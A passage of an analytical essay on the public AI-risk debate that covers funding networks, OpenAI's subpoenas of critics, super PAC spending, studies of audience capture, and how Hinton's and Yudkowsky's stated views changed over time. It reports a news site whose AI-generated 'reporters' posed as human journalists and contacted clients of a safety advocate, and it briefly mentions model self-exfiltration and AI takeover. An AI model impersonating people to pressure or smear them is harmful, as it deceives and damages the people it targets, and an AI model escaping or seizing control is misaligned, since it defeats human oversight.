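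Opposition to data centres seems to have grown in the months after Coxon's thread, which is further rough evidence that talk of extinction did not push present harms off the agenda. In October the mayor of New York City, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of New York's data centre moratorium at an assembly that AI Now co-hosted. Perhaps the opposition would have grown even faster without Coxon, but if Lennard's suspicion about the timing were right, it would more likely have weakened.

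The charge looks stronger when it is about AI researchers themselves. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* reports that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote speech on immediate risks such as addiction to chatbots. When someone in the audience complained that everybody already knew about those, she replied that she didn't see the discussions: "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." Counting papers and conference sessions would be a way to check her impression, and would be more useful than another survey of readers.

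### Donors, effective altruism and FTX

Critics of the safety movement's funding point out that a few donors support many of the people and groups that the public assumes are unconnected. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, distributes much of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has long been the largest funder of AI safety research, and it has also funded advocacy groups and the fellowships that place technical advisers in congressional offices. It helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays young reporters to work in newsrooms and publishes Transformer, where much of the best reporting on the movement has appeared. Tarbell says its funders have no say in what its journalists write.

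A donor can influence a debate without telling anyone what to say. If one foundation funds people who already agree with it, agreement among ten of its grantees is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers. This selection effect changes what the public hears by changing who gets to speak, and it can happen without any speaker changing position. The same donors also weaken this effect by disagreeing among themselves about what to fund. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and people around Yudkowsky have never forgiven effective altruists for helping the labs get started.

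The network's reputation suffered most in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's most famous donor. His charitable fund had promised more than $100 million to causes including AI safety, and FTX and its sister company had put about $500 million into Anthropic. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million to the bankrupt company.

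The scandal is good evidence about some people's judgement, because leaders of the movement had praised Bankman-Fried in public and failed to see or ask where the money came from. An organisation that missed this might also misjudge an AI company that promises to be careful. But the scandal has no bearing on whether anyone can control a superintelligence, and no one has shown that the AI researchers he funded knew of the fraud.

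The collapse of FTX probably also changed who spoke for the cause. FTX had given money to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction six months after the collapse. People remember the statement for the signatures of Hinton and Bengio, neither of whom owed his standing to effective altruism. The movement's best-known donor was awaiting trial, so it had good reason to make its scientists more prominent.

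### The same test for sceptics

Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should also discount reassurance from people who profit when the public is calm. The table therefore lists the interests of people on both sides, but being listed doesn't imply that a person acts on them.

| Speaker | View | Interest in holding it | Interest against holding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | grave risk; development should be paced | the danger makes his product sound powerful, and new rules may burden rivals more | a slowdown would cost Anthropic revenue |
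| Coxon | the race is reckless | fame, and perhaps later work in oversight | he left before he owned any Anthropic shares |
| Bengio | grave risk | his non-profit, LawZero, takes money from donors who worry about AI | he could have earned far more in industry |
| LeCun | no threat to humanity | he worked for Meta for over a decade and now runs an AI company that Alexander values at $3 billion | little that is obvious |
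| Huang | extinction figures have no scientific basis | Nvidia sells the chips | little that is obvious |
| Gebru | extinction talk distracts | foundations concerned with present harms fund her institute | she lost her place at Google in a dispute over a critical paper |

LeCun gives detailed technical reasons for doubting that language models will become dangerous, and those reasons would be just as good if Meta had never paid him. His financial interest alone would make him a less credible witness than Bengio, but people who dismiss his arguments because of it are making the same mistake that he and his allies make about Anthropic's staff.

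Ball (2026) takes a harder line in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, partly because most of their predictions have been wrong. That standard would exclude LeCun and Huang as well as Amodei and Coxon. Most of those left would be academics, who also disagree with one another, as Bengio and Russell do with Melanie Mitchell.

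Some attacks on motives also rest on false or unsupported claims. After Coxon resigned, people online called him an entry-level employee and a Democratic operative. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected both descriptions and found no real evidence that Coxon was a Democratic operative. He suspected that false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic came from an inaccurate AI-written profile. Marcus thinks the prediction of extinction by 2030 is absurd, so he had nothing to gain by defending the man who made it famous. He considered Coxon a good source on what people at the labs think, but a poor one on matters outside his expertise. That assessment would hold even if, as reported, a PR firm booked Coxon's interviews.

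### Subpoenas and campaign money

In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to find out who was funding its critics. Musk was suing to stop the company from converting into a more ordinary business, and OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several non-profits that had criticised the plan, including Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the Midas Project. In October Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home while he was having dinner. He said OpenAI was demanding his private messages about SB 53, the California bill that Encode had supported, and he called this intimidation.

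Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that OpenAI was entitled to ask whether Musk was funding it. Encode said he wasn't. The brief made the funding question fair, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill to answer it. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the affair didn't "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so. Most people who read Calvin's thread had probably never heard of him, so OpenAI helped make one of its critics known.

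When Alex Bores, the state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress, he faced a much better-funded opponent, the super PAC Leading the Future. It had started in August 2025, and Fortune (2025) described its aim as countering the case for regulation made by Hinton, Bengio and others. In November it publicly named Bores as its first target. Think Big was the committee in its network that campaigned against him, according to Wikipedia's *Leading the Future*. According to The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million of the $75 million the super PAC had raised at the time of its count.

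Leading the Future said little about AI in its advertisements. It attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, whose software the immigration authorities use, which was likely to hurt him with Democratic primary voters in Manhattan. Bores said he had left the company over that work. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, is among Leading the Future's backers, so the donors probably did not object to the job itself. A campaign can lower a candidate's standing with voters without persuading anyone that he is wrong about AI.

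The attack certainly made Bores better known among people who follow AI policy. He told reporters that when a group announced it would spend millions against him because he wanted to regulate AI, he passed the message on to his constituents. Few state legislators get national coverage before a primary, and he got it largely because of the attack. It is unclear whether this helped him with voters, because the money that spread his name also spread the accusation. Separating the two effects would require polls of how many voters knew and liked him before and after the announcement, and the same figures for a rival whom no super PAC attacked.

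Transformer judged after the November elections that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups had done well. That fits the idea that such attacks can backfire, but Democrats made large gains that year, so a candidate's party probably mattered much more than who paid for the advertisements.

### The reporter who did not exist

In early 2026 Calvin got an email from a reporter called Michael Chen, who wanted written answers for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen said he worked for The Wire by Acutus, a news site, but Calvin could find no trace of him. He passed the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project. In April, Johnston published his findings as *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*.

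The evidence that a machine ran most of the site is strong. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that Acutus had published 94 articles since late December, and that detection software judged 69% of them entirely AI-written and another 28% partly so. Such software makes mistakes, but Johnston also read the site's code, which any browser could display. It contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a system for conducting interviews in writing. Acutus published 42 of the articles even though its automatic reviewer had marked them as needing revision. The typical review took 44 seconds from the first correction to the last.

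Acutus also used its invented staff against people who warn about AI. According to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*, "Michael Chen" contacted the campaign group in February about an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, describes a piece about John Sherman, the podcaster who had lost his job at the Center for AI Safety. Acutus wrote to the organisations listed as clients of Sherman's consulting firm and asked whether they would keep working with him. Hardly anyone read the site, since people had shared its articles on X only four times, but a letter from a supposed journalist can worry a client even if nobody reads the article.

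Johnston's case about who paid for Acutus is much weaker. Two of the four posts on X came from Patrick Hynes, president of the PR firm Novus Public Affairs, which lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client. Targeted Victory's chief executive, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the super PAC Leading the Future, which Brockman helps to fund. From this Johnston inferred that the super PAC might be using Acutus, and his headline said that the super PAC "appears to be funding it". Landymore called the links circumstantial and "not a smoking gun". OpenAI did not answer his questions.

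Every step in that chain can be true even if no money from the super PAC reached Acutus. The site also praised the drug industry, cryptocurrency and several Republican Senate candidates, and one article took a position that suited a home builders' association, another Novus client. That mixture is good evidence that a PR firm was serving its clients. But it also means there were many possible clients, and any who disliked AI regulation could have ordered the articles about AI.

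Others soon repeated the inference as fact. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) announced in May that Johnston had exposed Leading the Future as being behind the site. Obsolete wrote that Johnston had caught Leading the Future's sister group, Build American AI, paying a contractor that used AI "journalists". A contract or payment record would establish that, but the links that Tom's Hardware and Landymore describe include neither.

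The super PAC's link to OpenAI is also disputed, and OpenAI denies funding it. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, told Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* that Moffatt and his co-leader, Josh Vlasto, made every decision. OpenAI said its political chief, Chris Lehane, had been consulted when the group was starting but was no longer involved. But Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, had said that the corporate funders "all have a say".

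Johnston and Calvin had their own reasons to suspect OpenAI, which had subpoenaed both their organisations the year before. This hardly affects the findings about the site's code, which anyone could check by opening the same pages, but it matters more for the question of who paid, because there readers have to rely on Johnston's interpretation of four posts and a client list.

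## How attention could change a speaker's position, and how to test it

Critics who question the motives of people who warn about AI often also say that fame has changed these people. Some say it has made them more extreme, others that it has made them more certain, and others that it has made them too careful to say what they really think. Each claim could be true of someone, but a single process is unlikely to explain all three.

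Outsiders can check only what a speaker said, so they can tell that a stated position changed but seldom that the belief behind it did. The transcripts could look identical whether the speaker came to believe something new or worded the same belief differently.

### How attention could act on a speaker

Audience capture is the gradual change of a speaker's message toward what their followers reward. A speaker posts a mixture of remarks, the strongest ones bring the most likes and new followers, and the speaker makes more remarks like them. The new followers came for strong remarks, so they reward the next one even more. In *The Perils of Audience Capture*, Gurwinder describes political influencers on Twitter who started out moderate and followed "their increasingly extreme followers toward the fringes". His observations don't show how many other influencers stayed moderate.

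The critics may be wrong about what followers reward. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* analyses 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by politicians and news outlets. Mentioning the opposing political side predicted sharing much better than negative or moralising language did. If audiences for AI behave the same way, a captured speaker would attack the labs or the "doomers" more often, but might keep the same p(doom).

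Opponents can also influence a speaker's position. *Posting Politics* (2025), a Columbia doctoral thesis, models two producers who each choose a position to reach as many people as possible. If enough reactions come from people who strongly disagree, the producers can move apart even when the public isn't polarised, because angry replies spread a post just as well as approving ones do.

Short formats lead speakers to simplify. A television guest rarely has time to say that the risk is "10 to 20%, over a few decades, and nobody really knows how to estimate it", so viewers hear that AI may wipe us out. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring experts' forecasts, says in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton) that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants a lot of media attention. The short version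 sounds more certain, but the speaker can still give the full one on a podcast the same afternoon.

Public commitment discourages a speaker from changing position. Someone who has put a prediction in a book title, or left a job over it, would lose allies and perhaps donors by withdrawing it, and opponents would quote the retraction for years. Such a person can seem to have become more extreme when only their colleagues' views have changed. A scientist who has called the danger ridiculous would also find it embarrassing to start worrying about it.

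Speakers who want to keep their jobs, or keep meeting ministers, have a reason to tone down what they say. In an online discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind advised people to assume that anyone who addresses a large audience, especially on behalf of a large company, "will not be fully speaking their mind". As he understood it, companies let employees give on-the-record interviews if they trust them not to produce a hostile headline. Communications departments often demand the right to edit podcasts, and an employee who causes trouble probably stops getting permission. Jargon helps employees avoid hostile headlines, because "self exfiltration" sounds duller than a model escaping from a data centre.

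The DeepMind researcher said that he tried to say only true things and avoided subjects on which he couldn't say anything worthwhile. He admitted that people who watched his recent podcast interview might draw the wrong conclusions if they thought he was speaking freely. He considered this a real drawback but worth accepting, since he expected to do most of his good through research and influence inside the company. Another participant objected that such interviews give listeners the false impression that scientists have things under control. A third recalled being vaguely afraid to speak publicly while working at OpenAI, even when leaving the company would hardly have mattered to them. A lab's staff may therefore be cautious about what they say even if the lab doesn't enforce a rule.

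Coxon accused executives and senior researchers at the labs of softening their words for the press. Axios offered some support, reporting that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded increasingly worried over months of conversations. But Coxon named no executives, and checking his claim would require comparing the same person's private and public remarks. People also exaggerate in private, so their private remarks aren't always the sincere ones.

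These pressures can cancel each other out. A lab head gets more attention for a frightening statement but also more trouble from investors, so they may say much the same thing for years. A consistent public position is therefore weak evidence that attention had no effect.

### New evidence and new jobs

Someone who put the risk at 2% in 2020 and 20% in 2026 saw ChatGPT appear and AI agents attack another company in between. Such events would probably change some people's minds, so it could be a mistake to attribute the shift to attention. *Estimating Community Feedback Effect on Topic Choice in Social Media* (2021) warns of a similar mistake in research on ordinary users. When an outside event makes people switch to a new topic, an analyst may wrongly attribute the switch to the likes they received.

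Changing jobs can immediately change a speaker's interests and how freely they can speak. An employee who leaves a lab no longer has to protect the company, and may suddenly sound far more alarmed without having changed their mind or gained any followers. Hinton said he left Google so he could speak freely. An outside critic who joins a government or a company's board may become quieter just as suddenly. Public resignations are especially hard to interpret because the speaker becomes famous and leaves the job at the same time.

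### How the message can change when nobody does

Hosts and editors, like donors, can cause a selection effect by picking more extreme speakers. For example, talk shows might pick alarmed guests from a field of 1,000 researchers because they make livelier television.

| p(doom) | Researchers | Share invited | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| 20% | 150 | 4% | 6 |
| 90% | 50 | 20% | 10 |

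The average estimate among all 1,000 researchers is 11.5% (0.8 × 5 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 90). Among the 24 guests it is about 44%, even though nobody has changed position, because the most alarmed group makes up 5% of the field but 42% of the guests. A representative group of guests would have had to raise their estimates by an average of 33 percentage points to reach about 44%.

Suppose the shows used to pick guests at random, then switched to livelier ones after a frightening news story. A regular viewer would hear the average estimate jump from about 11.5% to 44% and could easily conclude that the experts had panicked, or that being on television had changed their views. Producers who preferred reassuring guests could just as easily make it seem that the experts had become less worried.

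Real researchers seem to be more worried than these invented ones, only 20% of whom put the risk above 10%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which about 40% of respondents put the risk of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. The paper's own survey of AI experts found that those who knew least about safety research were the least concerned. A producer who looks only for people who know the safety literature could therefore get a worried panel without intending to. Reading that literature may have made these experts worried, or worried people may be more likely to read it.

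### Famous forecasters

Tetlock's study of political forecasting, published as a book in 2005, is the evidence people cite most often against prominent experts. He recruited 284 of them and collected their forecasts over some 20 years, according to Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't*. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) puts the total at about 28,000 predictions by economists, political scientists, journalists and others whose work involved forecasting. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, explains that the experts typically divided the probability among three outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position. On average they did barely better than someone who gave each outcome a one-third chance.

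Tetlock found that experts who applied one big idea everywhere, whom he called hedgehogs, made worse predictions than foxes, who combined many smaller ideas and were less sure of themselves. The hedgehogs also got more media attention. According to the Journal of Accountancy's summary, specialists in demand with the media did even worse than colleagues who got less attention.

The connection between balanced thinking and fame is fairly weak. Stafforini's *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs* reproduces a passage in which Tetlock reports that more balanced thinkers were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less in the limelight (0.28). The second correlation means that differences in balance account for only about 8% of the variation in prominence (0.28²), so there must have been many well-known balanced thinkers. Tetlock wrote that causality surely runs in both directions, since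 overconfident experts may be more quotable and may also seek more attention. But in both examples, overconfidence leads to attention. The correlation compares different experts rather than the same expert before and after becoming known, so it fits the selection of overconfident experts at least as well as the idea that fame changes people.

Tetlock also scored pessimists and optimists separately. In *the problem with punditry*, he reports that "doomsters" gave a 70% chance to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time, while "boomsters" gave 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time. These results are a reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of disaster or equally sure that all will go well. It would be a mistake to shrink Hinton's 20% by the same ratio, to about 3%, because the doomsters' error was to call unlikely events likely, and Hinton already calls extinction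 unlikely.

No one can score forecasts of extinction the way Tetlock scored forecasts of elections and growth rates. His work applies to AI mainly as a warning that editors don't reliably choose the most accurate experts. Tetlock said in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes* that using his book to justify ignoring experts altogether was a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

In his data, foxes who were surprised by an outcome moved their estimates by about 59% of what probability theory required, according to Collins, while hedgehogs moved by 19% and sometimes in the wrong direction. Both groups were anonymous volunteers with little public embarrassment to fear, so a famous person's refusal to change position may also have little to do with fame.

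### Who gets into the news about climate change

*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) is a larger count of who gets coverage, in this case on climate change. The researchers searched about 100,000 articles for the names of 386 contrarians, who dispute the scientific consensus, and 386 of the most cited climate scientists. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles, but in 30 mainstream outlets the groups were almost equal, with 2,482 articles against 2,463. When the researchers compared only the 224 contrarians who had published at least one scientific paper with the 224 most cited scientists, the scientists appeared in 38% more mainstream articles.

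These figures don't show that taking a contrary position wins a person more coverage. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) say in *Addendum* that they did not aim to measure that, and they ignored whether an article praised or criticised the person it named. They took their contrarians from the speakers at a sceptics' conference, the people who wrote a dissenting report and a website that profiles people who dispute climate science. Many of these people were on the list because they were already active in public, whereas the scientists were chosen by citations.

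The comparison with AI is also awkward because AI researchers have no such consensus. Hinton and LeCun can each find eminent colleagues who agree with them, so it isn't clear which of them would count as the contrarian. The difference between outlets probably does apply to AI, though. Someone who follows the AI debate on blogs and podcasts may hear from different people than a newspaper reader does, so the two could disagree about whether "the experts" have become more extreme.

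### What likes and shares do to later posts

Research on social media comes closer to testing audience capture, because it can link a particular reward to what the same person does next. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues followed 7,331 Twitter users through 12.7 million tweets, using software to detect moral outrage. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day.

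The researchers then ran two experiments with 120 people each on an imitation of Twitter. Participants chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one. In one experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them increasingly often. But participants had an incentive to collect as many likes as possible, so the experiment shows that people can learn what an audience wants but doesn't show that they adopt its opinions.

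An effect of 2–3% per doubling of likes is small, but fame can multiply a person's likes many times over. If each further doubling had the same effect, which the study didn't establish, a thousandfold increase in likes (about ten doublings) would produce 22–34% more outrage, a noticeable change of tone. Brady and colleagues note that they measured the outrage people expressed, not the outrage they felt. They also found a weaker effect in people who had been tweeting for longer, as many well-known scientists have.

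Other studies measured how much people post rather than what they say. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people and found that they posted again sooner when they had been getting more likes. *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media* (Turner, Gunschera and colleagues, 2026) found that habit also influenced posting among 2,696 Twitter users, especially the most frequent posters.

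*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) analyzes the largest experiment, a two-week trial covering 4.9 million Twitter users in which Twitter showed some randomly chosen users' posts more prominently. One extra like, reply or share made the average user spend about 8 more seconds on the site, but the most responsive 1% spent over two minutes more. If opinions respond as unevenly as time spent does, audience capture could be strong in a few speakers and almost absent in the rest, and an average would not show this difference.

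An experiment on Reddit did look at content, and suggests that recognition can make people repeat themselves. In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, researchers anonymously gave an award to posts by 905 randomly chosen users. The recipients wrote longer posts and posted more often, particularly if they were new to the site, but they explored new material less. An earlier version was titled *Peer Recognition Increases Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty* (2019). In separate Reddit experiments, *Posting Politics* found that awards seemed to make new users comment more but had little effect on veterans.

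None of these people were debating a technical question they had staked their careers on. The results probably apply better to someone who started making videos about AI last year than to Hinton or Bengio, who had published for decades before the public noticed them.

*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) found that people whose opinions became more extreme watched content with more anger and grievance. The channels most popular with them consistently produced such content. This could be because creators give an audience what it wants, or because angry viewers find creators who were already angry.

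### A test for changed positions

Researchers can test whether attention changed a particular speaker's position by comparing a dated statement from before the speaker became prominent with a later one. The early statement should predate the remark that made the speaker famous. People often become famous for the most striking thing they have ever said, so what they say next will probably be milder even if fame has no effect on them. The two statements should also come from similar formats, because comparing a scientific paper with a television clip mostly measures how much the speaker simplified for television.

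The speaker's earlier and later statements have to be about the same event, over the same time span and under the same conditions. If the earlier statement contains no number, researchers can still check whether the speaker already considered the danger real, how soon they expected it and what they wanted governments to do. A speaker can demand a much stronger remedy without having raised their estimate of the risk.

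The next step is to list what happened between the two dates, including new results in AI and any change of employer. A speaker's explanation for changing position is more credible if they gave it at the time and named something specific, since anyone can find a respectable reason afterwards.

A final test is to compare the speaker with less famous people who held the same view at the start. Suppose a researcher put the risk at 10% in 2021, became famous, and put it at 30% in 2026. Colleagues who also said 10% in 2021 but remained obscure now say 25% on average. They saw the same news, so the news probably explains about 15 of the 20 points, which leaves 5 for fame and everything else peculiar to this person. If the colleagues' answers now range from 10% to 40%, a gap of 5 points is well within ordinary disagreement.

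The colleagues' jobs should be similar to the famous researcher's, or the comparison will confuse the effect of fame with the effect of freedom to speak. The colleagues may also have been listening to the famous researcher, in which case some of their 15 points are an indirect effect of fame. The main practical difficulty is that obscure people leave few dated statements. An annual survey that put the same question to the same few hundred researchers would solve much of this problem.

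| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Audience capture | the message grows stronger after well-received remarks, and obscure colleagues move less |
| Simplification | short interviews sound more certain than long ones from the same month |
| Public commitment | the speaker stays put while colleagues move |
| Keeping access | the speaker is milder while in a post and blunter soon after leaving it |
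| New evidence | famous and obscure people move about equally |
| Selection | each person's record is flat, although the average guest sounds different |

One person's record may show several of these patterns at once. Softening a position to keep access is the hardest to establish, because people usually share their franker views only in private. Emails released in a lawsuit would help, as would statements from the first weeks after someone leaves a company, before a new audience has had much time to reward particular views.

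## What seven public figures said before and after they became prominent

Hinton, Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo, Altman, Amodei, LeCun and Marcus all spoke or wrote about advanced AI before they were "widely known", which here means known to people who don't follow AI. Comparing their early and later statements can show whether their stated positions changed, and whether they changed before or after the public attention. Nobody surveyed their less famous colleagues year by year for comparison, so the last column of the table gives only the explanation that fits best, sometimes by a small margin.

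| Person | Widely known from | Before | Since | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | May 2023 | 2015: superhuman AI "no sooner than 2070", and probably bad | danger perhaps within ten years; about 10% chance of extinction | new evidence |
| Yudkowsky | March 2023 | build safe superintelligence; by 2022, expect to fail | a worldwide ban | most of the change came before the fame |
| Kokotajlo | June 2024 | 2050, then "this decade" | 2027, then 2028, then about 2030 | new evidence |
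| Altman | late 2022 | 2015: superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity | 2023: license it; 2025: prior approval would be "disastrous" | political and commercial position |
| Amodei | 2023 | 2016: research on AI accidents | tests before release, then transparency, then a slower pace | new evidence and a political opening; commercial motive not excluded |
| LeCun | 2023 | 2019–2020: no drive to dominate; language models a dead end | the same | conviction or public commitment |
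| Marcus | May 2023 | 2012: deep learning is only part of the answer | the same, with a narrower meaning | long-held view, defended by reinterpretation |

### Hinton

Hinton was gloomy about AI when hardly anyone outside computing knew his name. According to *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker article of November 2015, he told Nick Bostrom that he was "in the camp that is hopeless". He expected political systems to use superhuman AI to terrorise people, but he didn't expect it before 2070. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". According to Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, Hinton used to answer such questions by quoting Robert Oppenheimer on problems that are "technically sweet".

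Hinton already thought the technology was dangerous, and by May 2023 he had changed his mind about when it would come. He told The New York Times that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away or more, and two days later he wrote on Twitter that he now expected it in 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". He had spent years trying to make computer models learn more like brains because he assumed brains learned better. After seeing the newest language models, he thought digital systems might already have the better method. He gave this specific explanation at the time, and he reached the view before the interview that made him famous. Bengio changed his mind in the same months and cited the same generation of models.

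Four days after the Times article, Romero (2023) complained in *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk* that most journalists and readers were misinterpreting or mischaracterising Hinton's claims.

The same thing happened to Hinton's probability estimates. The Times interview contained no percentage, although Lichtenberg attributes the figure of 10–20% to it. Hinton later spoke of a one-in-ten chance, and in December 2024 BBC Radio 4 asked him whether he had changed his mind. "Not really, 10 to 20 per cent", he said. When the interviewer remarked that this was going up, he answered "If anything". Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024) reported that he had warned the chances had increased.

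In 2025, according to Fortune, he gave the same 10–20% for a different event, AI systems taking control away from people, which need not mean extinction. He called the figure a "wild guess". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is only giving a "gut feeling". In a 2024 talk, he had said that his own impression was above 50%, and that he lowered it because colleagues he respected disagreed. Anyone who tracks his p(doom) therefore has to check both which event a figure refers to and whether he has adjusted it for his colleagues' views.

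When asked on Newsnight in September 2026 about an estimate for the next ten years, he said that 10% was not unreasonable. 凤凰网 reports that the presenter was surprised he broadly agreed with the estimate. If he also meant ten years, his estimate had risen, because the earlier 10–20% over three decades is a lower risk per decade. A rise of that size would be expected if he had kept roughly the same total risk but brought the date closer.

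El País then published an interview on 21 October under a headline that quoted Hinton as saying "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". Six weeks earlier he had called 1% silly, and in an interview published eight days before, he had defended 10%. The headline gives no time span. He may have meant a narrower event, or he may have said something like his 2025 remark that the chance of a takeover was "very likely more than 1%", which loses most of its meaning when shortened. He may also have changed his mind. I would not conclude much from one headline, but an expert captured by frightened followers would have been unlikely to say 1% that month.

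His proposals have changed more than his estimates. On 60 Minutes in October 2023, he asked for more experiments, government regulation and a treaty banning military robots. He also worried that AI systems would be good at manipulating people because they would have learned from "all the books by Machiavelli". Fortune (2024) quoted the interview when he won the Nobel Prize. Hogg (2023) reports that he expected AI to become self-aware in time and make humans the second most intelligent beings on the planet.

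In August 2025 Hinton suggested giving AI "maternal instincts", so that it would care about people. According to Fortune (2025), he reasoned that a superintelligence will want to survive and gain control, so people cannot expect to stay in charge of it. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. A year later, in remarks Ma reported, he said that current AI systems care mainly about achieving whatever goal they have been given. TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* adds that an AI's care for people would have to be unconditional, and that he thought only other "AI mothers" could restrain one that went wrong.

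Hinton had compared AI and people to parents and children ten years before his 2025 proposal, although the proposal sounded like a bid for headlines. In the 2015 New Yorker article, he said that asking whether people could control a superior AI was like asking whether a child can control its parents. It could happen with a baby and a mother, he said, because of "biological hardwiring", but otherwise the track record was poor. He was using the exception to show how unlikely control was. He later proposed building the same kind of instinct into AI, though nobody has shown how to train it.

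By October 2026 Hinton was calling for formal oversight of AI. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarises a 55-minute interview in which he said companies should have to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it, as drug makers must, and that there might be only a year or two left to prepare. He had heard the idea at the senators' briefing in September. A week later he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). He also said that AI development would not stop, which is hard to reconcile with his signing the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. He could answer that other AI development would continue under such a ban, or that he can ask for a ban without expecting to get it.

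Jensen Huang objects to Hinton's accuracy, not his fame. "All of his predictions have been wrong", he said in September 2026. Constantin reports Hinton's reply that a few years ago people had dismissed the idea of AI agents learning to talk to one another as science fiction, "And it's all happened". At least one of Hinton's predictions does support Huang's criticism. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. He later admitted that he had spoken too broadly and got the timing wrong. The mistake counts against him as a forecaster, but he made it seven years before the public knew him, so he did not start overstating because he became famous.

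### Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence quickly. Within a few years he had decided that a carelessly built one would be lethal, and the institute's aim became to design a safe one before somebody else built a dangerous one. In 2004 he published a long proposal for the goals such a machine should have, but almost nobody outside a few mailing lists read it.

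Yudkowsky lost hope between 2020 and 2022. MIRI said in late 2020 that its main line of research had made too little progress. In a discussion published in November 2021, Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim". On 1 April 2022 he wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem" and that people should aim to die with dignity. Some readers wondered whether this was an April Fools' joke, but the list of 43 reasons for expecting disaster that he published in June was plainly serious.

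All of this came before the TIME article of March 2023, so public attention did not make him a pessimist. He already had a smaller, devoted audience, who had followed his blog posts since the 2000s and his Harry Potter fan fiction since 2010, and such an audience can also reward a writer for what he says. But these readers did not all agree with him. Paul Christiano, one of the most respected among them, responded to the June list within days with a long account of where he agreed and where he thought Yudkowsky was far too confident.

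The remedy he proposed did change around the time he became famous. In June 2022 he wrote "We can't just 'decide not to build AGI'" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas), because the chips were everywhere and the methods kept leaking out. Nine months later he asked the world's governments to decide not to build it and to track the chips. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and a thousand people had signed a letter asking for a pause. He still didn't expect governments to agree, but he may have thought a proposal that was hopeless among specialists was worth making once millions of people were listening. He published it before he could know how they would react, which counts against audience capture.

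His position has barely changed since then, though he has published a bestselling book and nearly four years of new models have come out. His critics think he can't take back "everyone dies" now that he has put it in a title. Some add that language models have turned out to understand what people want better than his early writing led them to expect, and that he should have become less worried. He replies that the difficulty has always been getting a superhuman system to act on human wishes, not to understand them. His record would look the same whether he was holding to a public commitment or simply still believed what he said. One could tell which if he had said in 2022 what evidence would lower his estimate to, say, 50%, and that evidence had since arrived.

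### Kokotajlo

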